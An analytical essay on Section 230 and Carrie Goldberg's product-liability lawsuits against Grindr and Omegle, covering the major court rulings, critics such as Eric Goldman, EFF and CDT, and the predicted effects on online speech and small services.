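# Section 230 Defenders' Criticism of Carrie Goldberg's Lawsuits Against Online Platforms

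## Section 230 and Goldberg's claim that an app can be a defective product

Carrie Goldberg is a New York lawyer whose clients have suffered stalking, blackmail or sexual abuse through online services. She opened her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, in 2014, and since 2017 she has sued several of those services under product liability, the area of law that covers defective cars and household appliances. She argues that an app is a product, and that if its design makes it dangerous, the company that built it should pay for the injuries, even when a user inflicted them. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Defenders of Section 230 see her argument as a way around the statute, and they expect online speech to suffer if courts accept her argument.

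### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its bulletin boards. Under that ruling, a service was legally safer if it never looked at its users' posts than if it tried to moderate them. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Floor64, Inc. d/b/a The Copia Institute*, which defends the statute, Gellis (2022) told a federal appeals court that Congress wanted services to carry more good speech and remove more bad speech, and tried to make both legally safe. Goldberg (2024), in *Legislative Proposal to Sunset Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, gave a House subcommittee much the same history but said the companies used the protection without doing the moderation.

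The core of Section 230 is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1), which appears with the rest of the law in the Oregon State Bar's *Cracks in the Foundation* (2022). Under it, anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that lets many users reach a computer server, so the term covers websites and apps. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, a service that helps make content unlawful becomes a provider of that content and loses its protection.

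The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, breaks the sentence into three parts. Section 230 protects a defendant if:

- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the claim rests on information that someone else provided;
- the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

The defendant must establish all three elements. The first is seldom seriously disputed, and Goldberg's own filings mostly conceded it. Herrick's amended complaint described Grindr as an interactive computer service, though his lawyers tried to argue otherwise on appeal, and A.M.'s complaint described Omegle as one. The dispute is usually over whether the claim depends on third-party content and whether it treats the defendant as a publisher. "Publisher" is a term from defamation law, where a newspaper that prints a libel can be liable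 along with the person who wrote it. Courts use it for editorial decisions such as whether to post, withdraw, delay or change content.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress removed the statute's protection against certain sex-trafficking claims through a law known as FOSTA. The statute has no exception for product liability, which is mostly state law, and it overrides any state-law claim that is inconsistent with it. So Goldberg has to show that her claims fall outside subsection (c)(1).

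### Defective design and failure to warn

A portable electric heater that tips over easily and keeps running on its side can set carpets alight. If every unit was built exactly as designed, the fault is in the design, and a person who is burned can bring a design-defect claim. In many states, the claim depends on whether the maker had a reasonable alternative. Here, the maker could have added a cheap switch that cuts the power when the heater falls.

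Failure to warn is a separate claim about the same heater. If the maker knew that the heater overheats on a thin extension cord and didn't say so on the box, the buyer can sue over the missing warning, whether or not a better heater was possible. For either claim, the buyer has to prove causation, meaning that the missing switch or label made a difference to what happened.

A heater's manufacturer usually can't escape liability because a child knocked the heater over. Manufacturers have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and Goldberg relies heavily on that rule. The obvious weakness in comparing an app to a heater is that a heater burns people directly, whereas a dating app or chat site injures someone through another person, who does much of the damage with words and pictures.

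### The two cases

In 2011, Matthew Herrick joined Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men that matches users by interests and location. He stopped using it in late 2015, while he was dating a man he had met there. They broke up in October 2016, and the ex-boyfriend began posting Grindr profiles using Herrick's name and photographs. The profiles presented him as looking for violent, unprotected sex. Men who answered them came to his apartment and to the restaurant where he worked, and some believed that any resistance from him was part of a rape fantasy.

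Goldberg has given different figures for how many men came to Herrick in person. The most careful account is in the 2019 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, in which she and her co-counsel, Tor Ekeland, cited the complaint. They told the Supreme Court that more than 1,100 men came over five months, with as many as 16 in a day and, on one occasion, six at his workplace within six minutes. A week later, in *Herrick v. Grindr*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Goldberg (2019) wrote of more than 1,400 men over ten months and up to 23 in a day. In her 2024 testimony, the daily peak was 33. The longer period could explain the higher total, but the rise in the daily peak is unexplained. The trial judge, Valerie Caproni, read the complaint a little differently, as saying that about 1,100 users responded to the profiles and many of them came in person.

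Herrick filed 14 police reports and obtained a family court order against his ex-boyfriend. He and people acting for him also reported the profiles to Grindr about 50 times between November 2016 and January 2017, and about 50 more times by the end of March. According to Goldberg and Ekeland, Grindr sent only automatic replies. Two smaller dating apps, Scruff and Jack'd, acted as soon as they learned that the ex-boyfriend was doing the same thing there. Herrick sued in January 2017, initially to get a court order to stop the impersonation.

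It is unclear how the visitors found Herrick. Goldberg and Ekeland wrote that Grindr's location feature steered the men to him with GPS precision. They suggested that the app was leaking his coordinates, or that the ex-boyfriend had exploited a flaw in its code or used software that fakes a phone's position. Caproni pointed out that this contradicted an earlier hearing. Counsel had agreed there that Grindr did not have Herrick's location, since the app was no longer on his phone, and that visitors got it from the ex-boyfriend's direct messages. The difference matters because a direct message is third-party content. No one tested either version, because the courts dismissed the case before discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence.

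The second case concerns Omegle, a free site that paired strangers at random for text or video chat under the slogan "Talk to strangers!" It opened in 2009 and had around 66 million visits a month by 2021. Users did not register or give a name. Its rules required them to be at least 18, or 13 with a parent's permission, but Omegle did not ask anyone's age. These details come from *Complaint* (Long, Goldberg and Leeds, 2021), which opened the case of a young woman known in court as A.M.

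In about 2014, A.M., an 11-year-old in Michigan, used Omegle alone for the first time, and it paired her with Ryan Fordyce, a man in his late thirties. He asked her age and she told him. Over a fifteen-minute chat he won her trust and asked for her contact details so they could stay in touch off the site. That night he got her to send photographs, first of her smile and then of her body. For the next three years he used threats to extract more, made her perform for him and his friends, and sent her back onto Omegle for set hours to find other girls. When Canadian police raided his home in January 2018, they found 3,055 files of child sexual abuse material, including 220 of A.M.

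The core of A.M.'s allegations is better established than most of Herrick's, because Fordyce pleaded guilty and admitted meeting A.M. on Omegle. Goldman writes in *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal* that Fordyce was sentenced to more than eight years. A.M. sought $22 million from Omegle. The site shut down in November 2023, days after the two sides agreed to settle.

### Goldberg's argument

Goldberg wrote of Grindr, "If you can't control your product, it's dangerous." Dissent (2018), a pseudonymous privacy blogger, reproduced the passage in *Matthew Herrick v. Grinder*. The full argument, in the Lawfare article and the Supreme Court petition, has four premises.

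1. **The app is a product.** Grindr designed software and put it on the market, so it owes the public what any manufacturer owes. Courts do not have to grant this. Omegle asked for dismissal of A.M.'s case on the separate ground that its website was not a product at all.

2. **The danger was foreseeable.** Grindr served millions of people and used their locations to bring strangers together offline. It was "an arithmetic certainty," Goldberg wrote, that some of them would be stalkers and rapists. Herrick could add that Grindr had heard about this particular stalker a hundred times.

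3. **The company could have designed it more safely.** Goldberg and Ekeland listed tools that other companies already used: identity checks, blocks on software that hides a user's connection, and photo-hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that a computer can find copies. Grindr's lawyer had agreed in court that the company could shut out an abuser only by email address, so that he could return with a new one.

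4. **The duty does not depend on what any user wrote.** Goldberg said that she was not suing over the ex-boyfriend's words in the profiles or messages. She was suing because Grindr had built an app from which it could not exclude a known abuser. A claim of that kind, she concluded, does not treat Grindr as a publisher, and Section 230 does not reach it.

The suit depends mainly on the fourth premise. A court could accept the other three and still dismiss the case, because Section 230 protects even companies that knew of a danger and could have prevented it, as long as the claim treats them as publishers of someone else's content. Goldberg objects to what she calls the "but-for" reading, under which the statute bars any claim for harm that would not have happened without a user's content. Under that reading, the fourth premise almost always fails, because the events leading to the harm nearly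 always include a user's message.

Her own list of remedies also somewhat weakens premise 4. Blocking disguised connections doesn't depend on what anyone writes. But Herrick's complaint also faulted Grindr for not searching private messages for keywords and not scanning profiles for his picture, and those are hard to describe as anything other than screening content.

A.M.'s case suits the theory better. Long and colleagues identified the defect as the combination of anonymity and the lack of any age restriction, which made it likely that children would meet predatory adults. Goldberg's colleague Naomi Leeds argued that the random pairing "occurs before content occurs," as quoted in C.A. Goldberg, PLLC's *Omegle lawsuit update*. Among the remedies, age verification, an adults-only rule and registration by phone number would change who meets whom, but software to catch predators by the language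 of their chats would still act on what users say.

The evidence of foreseeability is good, but its dates matter. In May 2015, after the site had paired A.M. with Fordyce, Omegle's homepage added an apparent admission: "Predators have been known to use Omegle, so please be careful." To show what Omegle should have known in 2014, A.M.'s lawyers relied on local news reports from 2011 to 2013 about predators on the site. The notice was up for much of the period in which Fordyce was sending her back to recruit.

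Both suits also included failure-to-warn claims. Herrick alleged that Grindr knew stalkers could use the app as a weapon and did not tell its users. A.M. argued that Omegle should have plainly told children not to use the site, and should have told everyone that it offered no way to report an abuser.

### What Goldberg wanted changed

After two lower courts ruled against Herrick, Goldberg and Ekeland asked the Supreme Court to hold that Section 230 covers only "publication torts," which are wrongs committed by publishing something, such as defamation. They also asked the Court to classify Section 230 as an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to raise and prove, and to stop judges from using it to end cases on a motion to dismiss. They argued that only Grindr knew how its location system worked and that Herrick could not find out without discovery. The Court declined to hear the case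 in October 2019.

Goldberg had already written that legislators must act if the Court would not, and over time she asked Congress for broader changes. In 2021 she proposed to a House subcommittee that services should lose immunity if they purposefully facilitate crime or are willfully blind to it, if they know of injurious conduct, or if they ignore a court order. She also wanted exceptions for the gravest conduct and injuries, including child sexual exploitation, cyberstalking and wrongful death. By 2024 she supported a bill to let Section 230 expire.

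Goldberg denies that any of this would make companies automatically liable. In *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, Goldberg (2021) argued that plaintiffs would only get the chance to prove their claims, and that the expense of doing so would keep weak cases out of court. Her firm had spent more than a million dollars' worth of lawyers' time on Herrick's case, which it lost. She also has a financial interest here, since lawyers in her field usually work for a share of what their clients win.

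### The critics

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, analyzes individual Section 230 rulings on his blog. He discloses there that he filed a rebuttal report in a different lawsuit, *M.H. v. Omegle*. In that case, a stranger on the site had manipulated an 11-year-old girl into undressing and captured images of her. The court dismissed the case without considering the reports.

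The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that litigates and campaigns for civil liberties online, joined the Center for Democracy and Technology in an amicus brief supporting Grindr in Herrick's appeal.

Mike Masnick founded Techdirt, a news and opinion site about technology policy, and its think tank, the Copia Institute. Gellis wrote Copia's amicus brief in *M.H. v. Omegle* and told the court that Copia itself depends on Section 230 because Techdirt publishes reader comments, which then numbered nearly two million. Techdirt has also used its Section 230 coverage to raise money, offering a coin commemorating the law's thirtieth anniversary to anyone who gave $100 or more.

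## Whether a design claim is really about what users say

### Is a service for talking a product?

Goldberg's first premise, that an app is a product, raises a question of state law that is separate from Section 230. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated the physical book as a product but not the information in it. The objection to Goldberg's theory is that, by the same reasoning, a chat site or dating app provides a service, conversation between its users, rather than a product.

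Goldman wrote in *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* that Herrick's lawyers were "styling the case as a products liability claim" to avoid an immunity that obviously applied. Grindr argued more narrowly in its *Herrick v Grindr 2d Cir Appellees Brief* that the app was not a product under the law.

Goldberg and her colleagues answered the objection in a later case against Grindr. They told the Supreme Court in C.A. Goldberg, PLLC's *Reply Brief of Petitioner* (2025) that California courts regularly apply product liability to online services and refuse to draw the line between products and services on a motion to dismiss. That is only partly right, because one of the rulings they cited, from the mass litigation over teenagers and social media, drew the line feature by feature. Sanchez (2025), in *Are Apps Products?*, explains that age verification, parental controls and screen-time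 limits resemble tangible property in a way that ideas and expression do not. Trial courts remain inconsistent on the question.

It seems sensible to judge each feature separately. A missing age check is a bit like a missing childproof cap, while a complaint about what someone said in a chat is closer to the mushroom book. But the objection helps Grindr and Omegle less than it might appear to. If an app counts as a product, a plaintiff can use strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. If it doesn't, the plaintiff can still sue for negligence, and Goldberg's clients have generally brought both kinds of claim. Neither of the appeals courts that ruled for Grindr needed to decide whether the app was a product, because both relied on Section 230.

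### The Herrick order

The Second Circuit ruled against Herrick in March 2019. His lawyers had argued that the claims did not arise from speech. The judges disagreed, writing that his ex-boyfriend's "online speech is precisely the basis of his claims." They reasoned similarly about location data. Herrick had stopped using Grindr before the harassment began, so any location the app sent out must have come from another user, his ex-boyfriend.

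More importantly, the judges found that the design claims treated Grindr as a publisher. They reasoned that the missing safety features would have made it harder for Herrick's ex-boyfriend to post the fake profiles, or easier for Grindr to remove them. Deciding what content to allow or remove is a publisher's work, so Section 230 barred the claims.

The judges rejected the failure-to-warn claim for a related reason. They wrote that it was "inextricably linked" to Grindr's failure to edit, monitor or remove the profiles. The claim also had a causation problem, because Herrick had closed his account well before the impersonation started, and a warning to him as a user would not have stopped someone else from posting in his name.

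Goldman called it "an easy Section 230 case" and cited the court's short unsigned order as evidence. In his view, the lawyers had targeted the weakest points in Section 230 doctrine but left it stronger, because another court had now rejected the defective-design argument. Techdirt's *Section 230 Holds On As Grindr Gets To Use It* also described the result as a straightforward application of the law.

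However, the order is a "summary order" that sets no precedent, so later courts can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Goldman acknowledged this and correctly predicted that defendants would cite it anyway. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) also cited it when supporting Grindr in the later case.

In a 2025 Supreme Court petition, Goldberg and her colleagues cited Herrick as an example of the "but-for" rule, which they called "a dead-in-the-water proposition for plaintiffs." That criticism is fair for the first half of the order, where the judges traced the injury back to the ex-boyfriend's speech, but weaker for the second half, where they looked at what the safety features would do. Most of those features would have worked by keeping particular profiles off the app. Herrick's best counterexample was a block on the ex-boyfriend's device, which would have shut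 him out whatever he wrote, but the judges treated it as another way of stopping the profiles.

### The speed filter and the Omegle ruling

Two years later, the Ninth Circuit gave Goldberg a more helpful precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat, a messaging app, had a "speed filter" that let users add their current speed to a photo or video. The parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash alleged that the filter, combined with Snapchat's system of rewards, encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. One of the boys had used the filter minutes before the crash.

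The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed. It started from the duty the parents wanted to enforce, a manufacturer's duty not to design an unreasonably dangerous product. Snap could have met that duty by changing the filter, without altering anything its users had posted. The claim also did not depend on "what messages, if any," a user sent, since the boys would have been in just as much danger if they had recorded their speed and shown it to nobody. The judges added that the result would be different if the parents had blamed Snap for showing their sons other users' videos of speeding.

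In July 2022, a federal trial court in Oregon applied *Lemmon* to A.M.'s case against Omegle. The court reasoned that Omegle could have met its alleged duty by designing the site "so that it did not match minors and adults," which would not have required it to review, edit or withdraw any content. The court also held that the case did not rest on third-party content, because the site connected people who should not have been connected "before any content is exchanged between them." It therefore refused to dismiss the design and failure-to-warn claims on Section 230 grounds.

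Goldberg made the same argument. After Omegle closed, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC wrote that the random pairing was the platform's own conduct and "preceded any user-to-user content."

### A match with no conversation

Goldman called the court's treatment of third-party content "obviously wrong" and imagined a version of Omegle that matches a child with an adult but never lets them communicate by text, sound or video. If the match itself is the wrong, Omegle has already breached its duty to the child, even though she has not been harmed and cannot be. Any harm must come from what the two users exchange, he argued, so the claim depends on third-party content.

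Goldman then suggested that the court could fix its mistake by holding A.M. to her own theory and treating her as having given up any claim for harm from the conversation. She would then lose under ordinary tort law, since the match alone did not injure her.

This is right about what caused the injury, and Goldberg's reply about timing doesn't answer it. The pairing did come first, but a newspaper also chooses its columnists before they write anything, and that choice is still editorial. The experiment also shows a real difference between A.M.'s case and *Lemmon*. If Snapchat had blocked its users from sending anything, a boy could still have crashed while trying to record a high speed.

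But Section 230 bars a claim only if it treats the service as a publisher of third-party content, not merely because that content helped cause the harm. To decide whether a claim does so, the Ninth Circuit looks at what the alleged duty would require the service to do.

In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a modeling website to find women, lured them to fake auditions, and drugged and raped them. The plaintiff said the site's owner had learned of the scheme from an outside source and failed to warn her. *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019) concerned a city ordinance that prohibited rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. Section 230 did not apply in either case, even though without users' posts the men would not have found the plaintiff and there would have been no bookings to process.

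| Case | Would the harm have happened without users' content? | What would the duty have required? | Did Section 230 block the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Internet Brands* (2016) | No | Passing on a warning | No |
| *HomeAway* (2019) | No | Refusing unlicensed bookings | No |
| *Herrick* (2019) | No | Blocking or removing fake profiles | Yes |
| *Lemmon* (2021) | Yes | Changing the speed filter | No |
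| *A.M.* (2022) | No | Not pairing minors with adults | No |

The answers about causation don't predict how the cases came out. What the duty required of the platform is a much better predictor, although *Herrick* comes from a different court. The thought experiment therefore shows an error in the Omegle ruling, but it doesn't show that Omegle should have won.

Goldman's position is consistent, since he also thinks the Ninth Circuit got *Internet Brands* wrong, and he called the Santa Monica ruling "terrible." His position is also close to the law in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. A student there sued Snap after a teacher used Snapchat to groom him, and the courts held that Section 230 barred his design claim, whose theory Goldman considers identical to A.M.'s. Seven Fifth Circuit judges wanted to reconsider the ruling but were outvoted.

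The harder question is whether keeping two people apart counts as publishing when nobody looks at what they say. CDT argued that it does, saying Section 230 covers any duty to moderate users' content, "including which users are allowed to communicate with each other." It also pointed to an awkward passage in the Omegle ruling, where the court said the design "led to the interaction" between A.M. and her abuser. If the interaction made the design dangerous, the duty amounts to preventing certain communications.

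The American Association for Justice (2024), a trade body for the plaintiffs' trial lawyers who bring cases of this kind, took the opposite view. It compared an age check to the duty at issue in a Fourth Circuit case, in which a credit-reporting website allegedly failed to verify that customers met legal requirements before letting them in. Section 230 did not protect the website because that duty had nothing to do with whether the information on it was improper.

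### Doe v. Grindr

The Ninth Circuit considered this question in a case with very similar facts. In April 2019, a 15-year-old boy in Nova Scotia, known in court as John Doe, joined Grindr by stating that he was over 18, which the app did not check. Over four days it matched him with four nearby men, and he alleged that each raped him. Three of the men received criminal sentences, and the fourth is still at large. Doe sued over the app's design, its lack of warnings and its promise of a "safe and secure environment," among other claims.

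The trial judge dismissed the case in December 2023, reasoning that Doe and the men would never have met without the profiles and locations that users had supplied. Doe's lawyers attacked this but-for argument on appeal in *Doe v Grindr Appellant Brief* (2024), along with the judge's failure to apply *Lemmon*.

Outside groups filed on both sides. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2024) supported Grindr, arguing in a passage EFF later quoted from their brief that Doe's claim was "based not on mere access to the app" but on messages and on what the men did afterward. This essentially applies Goldman's thought experiment to Grindr. CDT proposed a test that relied less on causation, under which Section 230 would apply if the duty required a service to monitor, edit, delete or prevent users' content.

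On Doe's side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) argued that Congress wrote Section 230 in response to the "moderator's dilemma" created by the Prodigy ruling. EPIC concluded that the statute bars only claims that would recreate the dilemma by requiring a service to monitor all user content and remove whatever is unlawful. The trial lawyers added that Grindr could check ages, or switch the app off near schools, without reading any profiles. They compared the location data Grindr received directly from users' phones to the internal booking data in *HomeAway*.

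Grindr won on every claim in February 2025. Judge Sandra Ikuta, writing for a unanimous panel, described the alleged duty as one to "suppress matches and communications between adults and children," which would require Grindr to monitor third-party content and prevent adults from communicating with minors. The opinion relied on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a man died after buying tainted drugs from someone he met on a website that recommended discussion groups to its users. The court held in that case that recommendation tools were neutral ways of helping users communicate, and Ikuta viewed Grindr's matching in the same way. She wrote that *Lemmon* was different because Grindr's features were "not independent of" its role as a publisher.

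The panel also rejected the failure-to-warn claim. *Internet Brands* involved a specific conspiracy that the company had learned about from an outside source, whereas Doe alleged only "a general possibility of harm." Grindr's promise of safety was too vague to enforce, and the panel considered it a description of the company's moderation policy.

Officially, Grindr did not win on the but-for argument. In a footnote, Ikuta wrote that it was "analytically insignificant" whether Doe's injuries would have happened without Grindr's role as a publisher, and repeated that the Ninth Circuit has rejected the but-for test. The ruling therefore has to rest on what the duty required, where the opinion offers the least reasoning. Checking a birth date at registration does not involve monitoring anyone's messages. In *Ninth Circuit Says Section 230 Preempts “Defective Design” Claims*, even Goldman, who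 welcomed the result, wished that the court had "said more about exactly why" *Lemmon* did not help Doe.

CDT probably offers the best defense of the opinion, arguing that a service that prevents one group of users from talking to another is moderating, whatever method it uses. But this is hard to reconcile with a Ninth Circuit ruling from the year before, *Estate of Bride v. Yolo*, which Goldberg quoted to the Supreme Court. Under a footnote in that case, Section 230 bars a claim only if moderation is "the only option" for meeting the service's duty. Goldberg listed several alternatives for Grindr, including identity checks, a way to opt out of location ranking, and an end to marketing aimed at minors. She also accused the panel of accepting that human beings are "content." That overstates what Ikuta wrote, but the opinion does not explain how excluding a person because of his age differs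 from excluding what he says.

### The Supreme Court petition and what remains of A.M.

The Supreme Court docket, *John Doe, Petitioner v. Grindr Inc., et al* (2025), lists Goldberg as Doe's counsel of record. Her firm filed the petition, number 24-1202, on May 21, 2025. Grindr waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in July, so the petition received more than routine consideration. The Court denied it without comment on October 14, as Ferrannini reported in *LGBTQ Agenda*. According to C.A. Goldberg, PLLC's *CAG in the News November 2025* (2025), Goldberg responded in an op-ed in The Hill that the firm had not asked the Court to "erase Section 230," only to follow the law as written.

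The denial left the Ninth Circuit's published opinion in force without endorsing it. Unlike the Herrick order, that opinion binds trial courts in that circuit, including the Oregon court that decided A.M.'s case against Omegle. The Omegle ruling never bound other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled.

Courts in the Ninth Circuit still follow the method of the A.M. v. Omegle ruling, asking what the alleged duty would require of a service and rejecting the but-for test. But how the ruling applied that method to matching mostly no longer holds. If a duty to stop Grindr from matching children with adults treats Grindr as a publisher, the same duty should treat Omegle as one. A.M.'s lawyers could have pointed out that Omegle paired people at random without using profiles or locations, and that its rules openly admitted some minors. These are real differences, but Ikuta's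 reasoning about preventing adults from communicating with minors did not depend on them. A.M.'s failure-to-warn claim would now be harder to win as well, because it rested on a general danger from predators.

Some judges would prefer a different rule. In 2021, Marsha Berzon of the Ninth Circuit wrote that she would have denied Section 230 protection to activities that "connect content users to each other" if precedent had allowed it. Both Omegle and Grindr connected users to each other.

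In *Doe v. Twitter*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit allowed another kind of design claim. Two people whom traffickers had coerced as minors into making sexual material sued over its spread on the site. The court let them pursue a claim that Twitter's system for reporting such material was defective, because Twitter could repair the system without engaging with any content. It also allowed a negligence claim over Twitter's failure to report the material promptly to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, objected that every plaintiff can allege a bad reporting system and that the judges had misdescribed *Lemmon*. Twitter remained immune from the federal claims and some of the product liability claims, and the Supreme Court refused in May 2026 to review that part of the ruling, according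 to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026).

The Twitter ruling is hard to reconcile with the ruling for Grindr. A better reporting system protects a victim mainly because someone then takes the material down, and Herrick's design claims failed in 2019 because of that same link to removing content. An age check at sign-up would protect a child without anyone removing a post.

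## What design lawsuits would do to online speech and small services

Defenders of Section 230 expect lawsuits that demand age checks at sign-up to suppress a good deal of lawful speech, even though the checks themselves would not remove any posts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Center for Democracy and Technology (2018) gave the fullest early version of this prediction in their amicus brief in Herrick's appeal.

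The two groups argued that if Grindr could be liable, other services would protect themselves by limiting who could join, screening what users wrote, and removing whatever drew a complaint, especially from anyone rich enough to sue. Big companies would use software to screen posts, but software is bad at judging context and would remove lawful posts by journalists, activists and artists. Small companies couldn't afford the screening or the legal fees, which a company would have to pay even if it won, so some would close and others would never open.

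The brief supports some of these steps better than others. YouTube's users were uploading about 400 hours of video a minute, so no staff could review everything in advance. Facebook was already moderating with software while Section 230 was in force, so fear of lawsuits like Herrick's was probably not the main reason. The brief gives no example or cost figure to support the claim that small services would close.

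The argument also has a gap because the brief starts by assuming that Grindr would be liable for what its users post, whereas Goldberg says she is suing over missing features, such as a way to block the ex-boyfriend's phone.

In a 2024 brief supporting Grindr against John Doe, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Woodhull Freedom Foundation argued that services would respond to design claims by dropping the features that plaintiffs attacked, such as anonymity and location sharing. They wrote that a service that offers anonymity may be "a lifeline" for religious minorities or LGBTQ+ people.

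In *Circumventing Section 230*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, Duffield (2021) examined Herrick's demand that Grindr block VPNs, which disguise a user's location and identity. The block would make it harder for a banned stalker to return, but it would also exclude or endanger people who use VPNs to get around government censorship. Governments that censor the internet are often hostile to gay people. Duffield expected suits over one feature after another to "dismantle the platforms piecemeal."

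He also calculated that automated screening of billions of messages a day, with an error rate of just under 1 percent, would wrongly flag millions of them. This is a serious objection to the keyword searches Herrick requested in his complaint, but it doesn't apply to a device ban or an age check.

### What happened when Congress and the courts narrowed the protection

The best evidence that services remove more than they need to comes from FOSTA, the 2018 sex-trafficking law. *What the Omegle Shutdown Means for Section 230* (Jurecic and Pompilio, 2023) describes companies avoiding anything that might get them sued. One stopped providing infrastructure to a social network run by sex workers. Jurecic and Pompilio see mounting evidence that the law has limited speech unrelated to trafficking. Some sex workers lost the sites they had used to work safely and moved to the street.

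So the first step in EFF's prediction has happened at least once, though FOSTA is an imperfect comparison for design claims. It created a new federal crime and left unclear what "knowingly assisting" trafficking meant, so companies had more to fear from it than from an ordinary negligence suit. Because knowing about trafficking could also expose a company to liability, it could protect itself either by deleting too much or by not looking at all. A company facing a design claim has less reason to avoid looking, because the plaintiff can argue that it should have foreseen the danger.

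Goldberg countered in her 2024 testimony by quoting EPIC's argument that the Ninth Circuit's repeated refusals to extend Section 230 had done no harm. Rental sites survived *HomeAway*, web forums survived *Internet Brands*, and services did not crack down on users' posts after *Lemmon*.

This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts collapse. It is weaker against the prediction that services will delete more, because nobody sees the posts that a nervous company removes or the forum that a founder decides not to open. The duties in those cases were also narrow. Snap could meet its duty in *Lemmon* by changing one filter, which is much easier than determining the age of everyone on a chat site.

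### The cost of winning

The usual source for defense costs is *Section 230*, an undated report by Engine, a nonprofit that lobbies for startups. Engine interviewed companies' own lawyers and outside counsel about what it costs to defend a claim over users' speech. Its executive director, Kate Tummarello, testified alongside Goldberg in 2024 that an average startup at the seed stage, the first round of outside investment, has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses.

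| Stage of the case | Engine's estimate | Months of a $55,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | $15,000 to $80,000 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Early motion for summary judgment, which asks for a ruling on undisputed facts | $15,000 to $150,000 or more | 0.3 to 2.7 or more |
| Defense through discovery | $100,000 to $500,000 or more | 1.8 to 9 or more |

Engine wants to keep Section 230 strong, and its highest cost figures are its least certain. Most of the lawyers could offer only "general guesses" about costs through discovery and into trial, and few had taken such a case that far. The pattern is still plausible, because discovery means paying lawyers to read documents, and a design case may also need expert witnesses.

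Tummarello argues that the threat of a lawsuit can change what a startup hosts, even if the startup never loses a case. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, while a defendant starts paying legal costs on the first day, so the cheapest response to a threat is usually to delete the post. One company in Engine's network lets people review how accessible public places are. If a restaurant objects to a wheelchair user's review, the site has little financial reason to keep it up.

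That example concerns a complaint about content, and Tummarello was opposing a bill to end Section 230 altogether. Design claims would produce the same pressure only if the restaurant could recast its complaint, perhaps by alleging that the site's system for reporting false reviews was defective. Goldman raised much the same worry about the *Doe v. Twitter* ruling. Even some who favor holding companies responsible for design share that concern. The advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in *Lawsuit Seeking Social Media Accountability for Buffalo Shooter Misses the Mark* against theories that "repackage content-based harms as product liability claims."

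Goldberg told the same hearing that none of this would flood the courts. Companies rarely rely on Section 230 alone, she said, so judges would dismiss weak cases on other grounds at the same early stage. She cited *Ziencik v. Snap* (2023), in which the court found no immunity but dismissed the negligence claim because Snap owed the plaintiffs no duty. She also pointed to anti-SLAPP laws, which 35 states had passed to protect people from suits that punish speech. Under many of these laws, a plaintiff who loses early has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

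*Ziencik* is a good example, but the rest of the reply is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's own cases. Anti-SLAPP laws protect defendants sued over speech, and her central claim is that her suits are not about speech. If judges agree with her, those laws may not help the defendant. She and Ekeland had also asked the Supreme Court to stop judges from using Section 230 to end cases before discovery. If plaintiffs need discovery to show whether a design was defective, some companies with safe designs will have to pay for that discovery.

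The economics of Goldberg's field give small services some protection, because a lawyer who works for a share of the award has little reason to sue over a trivial injury or pursue a company with no money. That probably protects the accessibility site fairly well. It gives less protection to a small dating app or chat site, where users can suffer injuries so terrible that even a doubtful case is worth bringing.

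### Keeping adults and children apart

The Oregon court that heard A.M.'s case treated separating minors from adults as a change Omegle could simply have made. Goldman objected that this made a hard problem look easy. Omegle would have had to authenticate every visitor's age, which it might not have been able to afford. Some people would have left rather than go through the check, and some minors would have got past it. Omegle would also no longer have matched visitors purely at random, which was its main feature.

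Goldman added that checking someone's age usually involves checking their identity, which raises the cost and the risk. A person who came to talk anonymously would first have to hand over sensitive information, which the company could then lose. He found it ironic that a measure to protect minors would expose them to new privacy and security dangers.

Goldman gave no figures for cost or error, so the size of these problems is hard to judge. The privacy point seems strong for Omegle, where many adults came for sexual encounters and a leak could have linked their names to those encounters. But Omegle could at least have asked visitors their age, even without full authentication. A.M. told Fordyce her age, so she might have told the site too, and asking would have cost almost nothing.

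Asking users their age would not have been enough, however. John Doe told Grindr he was an adult, and a predator can just as easily tell a chat site that he is thirteen. Goldberg's theory therefore pushes services toward authenticating users' ages, even though her complaints also list cheaper measures.

Goldman also objected that the redesign would treat every adult as a predator and every minor as a victim, when adults and minors often have good reasons to talk. He cited *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 Supreme Court ruling that struck down other parts of the Communications Decency Act to protect adults' speech online. His constitutional argument has weakened since he wrote in 2022. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages, although that law concerns sexual material, not conversation. Goldman is surely right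 that such contact is often harmless on a chess or astronomy forum, but Omegle is a poor example because it could put a child alone on camera with an anonymous adult.

### The end of Omegle

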